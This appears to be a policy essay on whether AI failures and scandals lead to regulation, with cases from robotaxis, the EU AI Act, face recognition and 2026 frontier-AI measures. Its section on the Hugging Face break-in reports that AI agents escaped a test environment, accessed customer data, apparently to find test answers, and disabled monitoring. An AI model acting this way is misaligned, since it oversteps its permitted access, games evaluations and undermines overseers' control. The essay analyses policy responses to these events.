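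In February 2026, a month after a Waymo struck a student near a school in Santa Monica, a House panel approved a new SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11. The bill would set federal safety standards, override state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without manual controls (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). Its sponsor, Bob Latta, presented it as a way to fill gaps in public safety (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). His Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). People can thus use the same crash to argue for stricter state rules or for replacing them, and, as with gun laws after mass shootings, the result depends largely on which party is in power.

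Driverless trucks have been less divisive. In May a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that includes the first federal framework for them. Manufacturers would have to show in a safety case that a truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. The bill would also require a human on board trucks carrying hazardous materials and vehicles, such as school buses, carrying mainly children (Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The safety case resembles the mandatory assessment that the NTSB recommended after Herzberg's death. The bill had not become law by mid-November, and safety campaigners were asking Democrats, who had just won the House, to abandon it. Their likely committee chair refused to start over, according to Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation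 Bill*.

The federal government is loosening the rules on how driverless vehicles are built and is only beginning to set rules on how they drive. California has tightened supervision of the companies that operate them. The bad publicity of 2026 may explain why standards for driving behaviour are on NHTSA's agenda, but it hasn't stopped the deregulation of vehicle design.

### Single crashes and crash rates

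Supporters of self-driving cars argue that attention to single crashes obscures how the cars compare with human drivers. Herzberg was one of more than 6,000 pedestrians who died on American roads in 2018, and very few of the others made national news. Waymo's researchers found that its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death over 56.7 million driverless miles than estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The company has an interest in that result, but the difference is large. If it is even roughly right, rules that delay these cars could lead to more deaths. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames the delay on lawyers who profit from crashes.

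One reply is that an average is weak evidence of how a robotaxi handles unusual situations. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, grants that a robotaxi may be safer on an ordinary road in normal conditions, but asks what it will do in unruly ones. A robotaxi crash can also reveal more about other cars in the fleet than a human driver's mistake reveals about other drivers, because the cars all run much the same software. The San Francisco crash, for example, exposed a fault in 950 Cruise vehicles.

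Self-driving fleets also have to drive for a long time before their death rates can be compared with the human rate. Using the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles when its car dragged the pedestrian, so its regulators couldn't have waited for enough data to make that comparison.

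Single crashes led officials to suspend Uber and Cruise, while the Autopilot recall followed a review of hundreds of crashes. The newest rules and plans instead mostly address repeated failures around fire engines, school buses and roadworks. Many of these incidents hurt nobody, so they would barely affect a crash rate, but residents and fire crews see them often and complain.

Better data may give crash rates more influence. The 2021 federal order required companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so nobody could calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. California's new rules require companies to report mileage as well.

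## AI models that can hack: the alarms of 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners. It said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, and it wanted the partners to secure their software first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The alarm was about what the model could do rather than any harm it had done. The incident that most resembles a public failure came in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. By then the US government had already acted several times.

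| Date in 2026 | Event | Type of action |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic restricts Mythos to selected partners | Company decision |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on frontier models | Instructions to federal agencies |
| 4 June | Two members of Congress publish a draft AI bill | Draft bill |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Existing export law |
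| 26 June | OpenAI confirms a limited release of GPT-5.6 | Government request |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in at Hugging Face | Public failure |
| 23 July | Part of the June draft becomes the FRONTIER Act | Bill |
| 30 September | California subpoenas OpenAI | Existing state law |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Existing state law |

### The June order

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), came about eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. It directs the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to help decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. The order also states that nothing in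 this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

The order's idea of trusted partners closely resembles Project Glasswing, which suggests that Mythos influenced the order. The timing is weaker evidence of that influence, because some of the order might have appeared without Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the order "long-anticipated", and it was one of several recent orders on AI and cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

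The order was also weaker than an earlier draft. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Trump planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the draft allowed for a review of up to 90 days. As with California's first chatbot law, the text became weaker while the subject was in the news.

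The order is a regulatory action, but it binds only federal agencies, so it isn't a targeted rule for AI companies. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials define the covered models too narrowly.

Germany also acted before the break-in. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June to set up an AI security institute, mainly to assess what advanced models mean for the country's cybersecurity. Researchers had proposed a broader institute in October 2025, according to LawAI, a legal research group, so the idea predates Mythos.

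### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, but Anthropic responded by disabling access to both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

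The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). By mid-July, officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

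The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order, although voluntary on paper, had created an involuntary licensing system in practice, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as involuntary, since the export controls rest on a separate law and the order doesn't force anyone to submit a model. But any developer that watched Anthropic lose its newest products for 18 days has a strong reason to cooperate.

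The export controls were the year's most forceful official response, and the government imposed them without a new statute or a public failure. A count of new laws would therefore be a poor measure of regulatory action, since it would include nothing for June even though the government had forced a leading company to withdraw two models.

### A framework the public can't read

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the framework said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, developers must limit their own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. That is a substantial gap if the concern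 is hacking, because a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

The framework's text was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether developers can still share models with foreign governments. Without the text, we cannot check whether the framework's wording matches the danger that prompted it, as we could with the deepfake and chatbot laws.

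The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". Semafor's *Reed's view* is less critical. It acknowledges that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence and that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars, but suggests that officials have little to hide because they are still working out how to evaluate the models. If so, publishing the framework would usefully show Congress how unfinished it is.

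### Was the public alarmed first?

The dates of official action are clear, but public concern is harder to measure. Search counts for the names involved would be misleading, as they are for ChatGPT. "Mythos" is an ordinary word, and software developers look up Hugging Face for their work.

News counts have a different problem, because the main AI security stories in June were about the president's order and the withdrawal and return of Anthropic's models. A jump in coverage that month would largely reflect what the government had done, so it could not show that public attention led the government to act.

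In October, the AI policy writer Hashim (2026) recalled in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that AI safety had been "much less politically salient" in June and July. By the autumn, a series of incidents with uncontrolled AI and warnings from companies' employees had changed that. This evidence is indirect, because it is one observer's impression and concerns politics more than public opinion, but it fits a sequence in which a company and government officials became alarmed first and wider concern came later.

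The content of the June order also suggests that officials, rather than voters, prompted it. Much of it deals with protecting military and civilian government networks, coordinating software repairs and hiring security specialists. The order also includes a classified benchmark, which would be an unlikely starting point for a politician trying to reassure a frightened public.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

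On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

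The break-in fits Birkland's idea of a potential focusing event better than the Mythos announcement does. The break-in was sudden, did some harm, and suggested that much greater harm was possible, whereas Mythos became known through a planned company announcement. However, OpenAI controlled when the public learned of the break-in, and the direct damage was small.

The break-in was also a different type of failure from the one that had worried officials in the spring. The June order is mainly about what attackers might do with advanced models once people outside the company can use them. OpenAI's agents were experimental models still being tested, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A government review shortly before release could come too late to prevent an accident during testing. Counting both episodes as "AI hacking" would overstate how closely the order matches the break-in.

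### California turns to old law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's disclosure. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public-nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares.

Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). As in the Cruise case, the dispute is partly about what a company told regulators and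 the public after its machines did something dangerous.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other labs have the same problem, that would be a good argument for a general rule, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's own precautions were adequate.

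The suit may have had other reasons besides the break-in. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Later events during the 118-day lag may therefore have strengthened the case.

California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, more than 50 incidents drew no public attention and were missing from databases built on news reports. They came to light only because a famous incident had led to an investigation.

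The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. The state's other requests could matter more, because it wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged violations.

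### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. One of its six initial sponsors, Erin Houchin, cited the event as "the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Another, Suhas Subramanyam, called the situation a "four-alarm fire".

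The break-in did not prompt the bill, though. The bill came from a draft of nearly 300 pages that its two lead sponsors had released on 4 June, almost seven weeks before the disclosure (Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, describes the draft's timing as probably connected to Illinois, whose legislature had just passed SB 315. Like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, SB 315 regulates developers of frontier models, but it also requires independent audits. A wish to replace differing state laws with one national standard explains the draft's date better than any incident does.

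The FRONTIER Act would require developers of frontier models to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. The largest developers would also need outside auditors to judge whether their safety practices are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation explains in an analysis of the bill that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would extend to models that companies use only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay. The bill therefore fits the July break-in better than the president's order does.

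In October Politico published a confidential draft of a rival bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The two proposals differ most on who could stop a dangerous model:

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers? | Licensed auditors for the largest | Evaluators who register with Commerce but need no licence |
| Who can stop a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
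| How serious must the danger be? | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| What happens to state laws on frontier AI? | Federal law overrides them | The same, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) is the source for Anthropic's threshold and reports that the danger must also involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Hugging Face break-in was both a cyberattack and an escape from controls. But the damage was far below the threshold, so Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that something much worse was about to happen.

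Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, and would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The draft also gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later. But Hashim prefers its provisions on company security, models that escape their developers' control and the automation of AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

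There is a reasonable argument for involving a judge. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic's newest models unavailable, then reversed itself without a clear public explanation, and the government could use an emergency power in a similar way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it worries about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. Anthropic says the draft reflects proposals it has promoted since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

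Congress does not appear to have passed any statute on frontier models by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 during the year, but before the break-in.

### Do warning shots work?

People who worry about AI catastrophes often talk about a "warning shot", an incident frightening enough to bring strong rules but limited enough to recover from. They hope politicians who ignore abstract arguments will respond to a real event. Others, closer to Kingdon's view, think incidents do little unless somebody already has a workable proposal and enough votes.

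The break-in at Hugging Face is close to the kind of event that some people hope will lead to regulation. In the four and a half months that followed, it helped bring about a state lawsuit and gave supporters of a federal bill a new argument, but it apparently led to no federal statute. The strongest government action of the year came before the break-in. This gives the hope little support, though it is too early to reject it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law 16 months after the Taylor Swift images, and Birkland looked for effects over two years. Hashim also expected stronger state laws soon.

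There is somewhat more support for the idea that prepared proposals matter. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could introduce it within two days because they already had a text. But the bill was still waiting for a vote months later, despite having sponsors from both parties and a recent incident to support it, so preparation was clearly not enough. Having several proposals ready can also make the outcome less certain. The same opportunity could be used to pass Anthropic's draft, which is weaker and would override state laws, so some developers could face fewer restrictions than before.

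Much as Birkland would expect, people also disagreed about what the break-in meant, and their interpretations support different remedies. Houchin treated it as a reason for more disclosure, Bonta as evidence of deception, and OpenAI as a challenge facing the whole industry.

The strong government response in 2026 came mostly through executive discretion, although both sides of the debate tend to assume that such a response will take the form of a rule. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* presents the June order as typical of governing through broad presidential discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Axios' *AI+ Government* likewise describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. This approach let officials act within days and reverse their decisions just as fast, as they did with Anthropic's models.

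These informal powers may also make a statute seem less urgent to the administration. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire, and its supporters will have to start again in a House that Democrats control.

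## AI rules made without a public failure

California and New York passed laws on frontier AI models in 2025, the year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Several other major AI rules, including the broadest, the European Union's AI Act, also came without a recent public failure of the kind they address, so a forecaster who watched only for scandals would have missed them.

### Three years of preparation in Brussels

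The European Commission traces its AI policy to a strategy it launched in April 2018. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, shortly before becoming the Commission's president, and a White Paper setting out options followed in February 2020. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), the Commission gives these commitments as reasons for the AI Act, along with requests from national leaders and the European Parliament. The Parliament attached its own draft regulation to a request in October 2020. The Commission published its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021.

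National leaders had complained that some AI systems were opaque and biased, so harm was part of the argument, but their complaints were about general weaknesses of the technology rather than a particular event. In Kingdon's framework, a change in politics, such as a new Commission with a five-year programme, can open a policy window without a scandal.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

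The Commission proposed to regulate AI according to its use. A program that screens job applicants would face strict rules, for example, while a spam filter would not. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, and others pointed out a gap. The draft had no answer to general-purpose models, which developers can build into thousands of different products. That is the account in Uuk (2026), *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the final provisions, so this is not a neutral account, but the dated drafts largely support it. (The Council in this table represents the governments of the member states.)

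| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia, then chairing the Council | Outside the Act unless combined with a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | Draft by France, then chairing the Council | Inside the Act if usable for high-risk purposes, with some duties |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Some high-risk requirements, with the details left for later |
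| June 2023 | Parliament's position | A separate regime for "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Final agreement | Duties for all such models, and more for the most capable |

Uuk describes the Slovenian draft of the EU AI Act as an early hint that general-purpose AI models might need separate treatment. That description is too favorable, since the draft would have exempted most of them, as Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) shows. The real change came with the French draft, which proposed to include them. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) dates that draft to 13 May 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released.

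OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the Council of the EU announced the governments' common position on the AI Act (*Council of EU*, 2022), far too soon for them to have negotiated it in response to ChatGPT.

Later EU rules were considerably stricter. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators, and that the European Parliament's June 2023 text was the first to take full account of such systems. Under the final Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

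ChatGPT drew attention mainly because people liked it. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and although stories about its mistakes were common, no single failure explains the interest. Given the French draft, some rule on general-purpose AI was likely even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably led lawmakers to make the rule tougher and give it its own chapter.

The boom also strengthened the opposition. France and Germany now had promising AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. On 10 November 2023 the two governments and Italy refused to accept tighter rules on foundation models, and the talks stalled (Bareis, 2023). *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes large technology companies pressing for weaker rules as well. Negotiators agreed on a compromise in December after a 36-hour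 session.

A rough comparison suggests that much depended on having a bill already under discussion. ChatGPT became famous in many countries at about the same time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer. By July 2026, only the EU among them legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The EU also has a huge market and a habit of regulating technology, so the open bill can't be the whole explanation, but lawmakers could add a new chapter to it.

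### Postponing the original rules

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which were central to the 2021 proposal. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)) and came into force less than a week before many of these rules would have begun to apply.

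One reason for the delay was that companies lacked the detailed standards they need to know how to comply. The European Parliament's research service reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendment "more cosmetic than real" because it mostly provides more time.

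The same amendment added the ban on nudification tools that followed the Grok scandal. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, a year before the hiring software rules, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. Rules made without a scandal do not always apply later, though, because the Act's original bans, on practices such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

### San Francisco's ban on face recognition

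On 14 May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to stop the police and other city departments from using face recognition. The first widely reported wrongful arrest in the United States based on a false match came later, when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. The *New York Times* reported his case that June. Police in New Jersey had already jailed another man, Nijeer Parks, in February 2019, but his case could not have influenced the vote because it did not become widely known until December 2020.

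The San Francisco ordinance grew out of a campaign that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its allies began in 2016 for a model law requiring elected officials to approve police surveillance technology. Nearby Oakland passed a version in 2018. Aaron Peskin, who sponsored the San Francisco ordinance, added a ban on face recognition to a law of this type.

There was evidence of errors. A 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial facial-analysis systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The ACLU then ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. The test got plenty of coverage, but the ACLU, which ran it, also wanted the law. This fits the explanation that political action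 comes first and attention follows.

The city's police said they were not using the technology when the ban passed, so it required little change. About two dozen state and local governments restricted face recognition between 2019 and 2021. Many acted after George Floyd's murder in May 2020, when police conduct was a national issue.

Some of these rules did not last:

- Virginia barred most local police from using face recognition in 2021, then allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022.
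- New Orleans banned it in December 2020 and let police use it for violent crimes from July 2022.
- California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the end of 2022, and legislators did not renew it.

Supporters of the reversals pointed to rising violent crime and more accurate software. Public attention had shifted to crime, which favoured the police. Face recognition also had existing support in police departments, which could cite particular crimes they wanted to solve.

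San Francisco kept its ban, though the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that its police had asked other agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches for them, none of which produced a match. In March 2024, voters loosened the city's controls on other police surveillance technology. It would have been a mistake to count these cities' bans as lasting rules on the day they passed.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

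In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI. It required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination when they used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. No particular incident preceded the law, which the legislature passed in less than a month. The Colorado Senate's majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, built on a bill by James Maroney, a Connecticut senator who had organised a group of state legislators interested in AI. The Colorado law's terms "high-risk" and "deployer" also appear in the EU's AI Act.

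Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations. Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025 and instead delayed the law until 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. On 27 April a federal court temporarily stopped enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

Four days later, Rodriguez and other Democrats introduced a replacement. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the replacement removed the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. People will still have to be told about automated decisions. If a decision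 goes against them, they can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider.

These duties begin on 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for more time on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, at least a year after the state finishes its detailed rules. The 2024 law was never implemented, as IAPP notes, so there is no record of whether it would have prevented discrimination.

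A law passed without a scandal may be easier to weaken, because its defenders can't point to a well-known victim. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which is compatible with that idea. But California legislators also weakened SB 243 just after the Raine suit had made headlines, so organised opposition can succeed even when there is a scandal.

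### Frontier laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill state senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024 with support from the Center for AI Safety's political arm and other groups. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency. Wiener then rewrote SB 53, a narrower bill he had introduced that January, to follow much of their report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

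The law took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires their largest developers to publish safety plans. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and the law protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act has similar origins. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes drew on SB 1047 and on AI companies' earlier voluntary safety promises. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, lowered the maximum fines and dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. AI Law Tracker, a compliance site, gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. Congress could still nullify both laws by passing a bill that overrides state rules on frontier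 AI.

Drafters who write a rule before a failure have to guess what the failure will look like. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it might not have qualified on that ground. Schwab and colleagues summarise a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which also found that SB 53 does not require reporting of near misses.

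### What predicted state AI laws before ChatGPT?

These examples show that a rule can pass without a scandal, but not what usually produces a rule. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), comes closest to a systematic answer for the early years. They used a list of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law.

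The study's main model predicts, for each state and year, whether the state passed its first AI law. A second version allows for more than one law per state. The 15 predictors include unemployment, inflation, income, education, party control, the ideology of legislators, earlier AI bills and whether neighbouring states had acted.

Unemployment had one of the clearest associations with a first law. In the main model, each extra percentage point multiplied the odds by about 0.35 (coefficient −1.04). Higher inflation also went with fewer laws. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators didn't want to seem enthusiastic about a technology that voters feared would take their jobs. Laws became more likely each year. States with full Democratic control or bigger economies also seemed more likely to act, but that evidence was weaker. Neighbours' laws made no clear difference.

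A separate analysis of about 3,000 votes by individual legislators found that Republicans had an 84 percent chance of voting for consumer protection bills, compared with 99.8 percent for Democrats. The parties did not clearly divide on other AI bills, many of which promoted the industry. In some models, higher unemployment and inflation were associated with more yes votes, even though they were associated with a lower likelihood of passing laws.

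The economic results should be read with caution. With 27 laws and 15 predictors, a few states could change the estimates substantially. Unemployment peaked in spring 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short, so legislators may simply have had less time for AI. The study also uses one national inflation figure per year, so the effect of inflation is hard to separate from the effects of other national changes that year.

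The study doesn't measure public attention or AI failures, so the steady rise over time could reflect growing public interest, growing use of AI, or lobbying. The study shows that states were passing AI laws before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, but particular scandals could still have prompted some of those laws.

### Did older scandals work slowly?

Perhaps these rules responded to older scandals. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software used to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring tool that marked down women. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, three months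 before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

One view is that each scandal adds to what officials and experts believe about AI, and a rule follows years later. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) write that high-profile incidents had driven shifts in AI policy, citing an Illinois law on AI in job interviews among other examples. Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, so their judgment is informed, but they make the claim in passing and don't test it.

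The content of the rules gives some support to the idea that earlier failures shaped them. Both the EU's AI Act and Colorado's original law covered hiring, and the EU classes many systems for deciding on public benefits as high-risk. During the negotiations, campaigners cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in calling for public bodies to assess how such systems affect people's rights, and the final Act requires assessments of that kind. The scandal probably influenced that clause, but it can't have prompted the Act itself, because the European Commission's White Paper on AI came out almost a year before the Dutch government fell.

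Colorado's 2024 law fits less well with the idea that accumulated scandals determine what AI rules cover. It did not cover criminal sentencing, even though the 2016 story about software that predicts reoffending was perhaps the best-known American example of algorithmic bias.

The larger problem is that the theory is almost impossible to disprove if it sets no limit on the time between a scandal and a law. Suppose scandals about biased software occur at random, once every two years on average. About 92 percent of dates would then have at least one scandal in the preceding five years, so a scandal would seem to have prompted nearly every law. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after a scandal, or a sponsor who cited one before having to persuade the bill's critics.

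Slow accumulation explains the frontier laws least well, because when Wiener, Bores and Gounardes wrote their bills, warnings had accumulated but no AI catastrophe had occurred. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and its political arm backed SB 1047 the following year.

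## Which spikes were followed by rules, and why

The table below compares twelve attention spikes. If a failure clearly belonged to one state, the table counts that state's rules. For national failures, it counts federal rules, or state rules where Congress has passed nothing. The Grok row counts Britain's rules, which included a new ban passed before the EU's.

| Spike | Text already pending? | Early official action | First targeted rule | Lag to adoption | Does it still stand? |
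|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, March 2018 | Federal bills, mostly to loosen rules | Arizona suspended tests after 8 days | None | – | – |
| Tesla crash in Texas, April 2021 | None known | Federal investigation | Federal crash-reporting order | 73 days | Yes, but looser since 2025 |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | None known | California suspended permits after 22 days | California law on traffic violations and emergencies | About 12 months | Yes |
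| Westfield deepfakes, November 2023 | State and federal bills | New federal bill within weeks | New Jersey law | 17 months | Yes |
| Biden robocall, January 2024 | FCC inquiry and FEC petition | State investigation after 1 day | About 15 state laws | Under 12 months | Partly: a court struck down California's |
| Swift deepfakes, January 2024 | House bill | Senate bill after 6 days | TAKE IT DOWN Act | 16 months | Yes |
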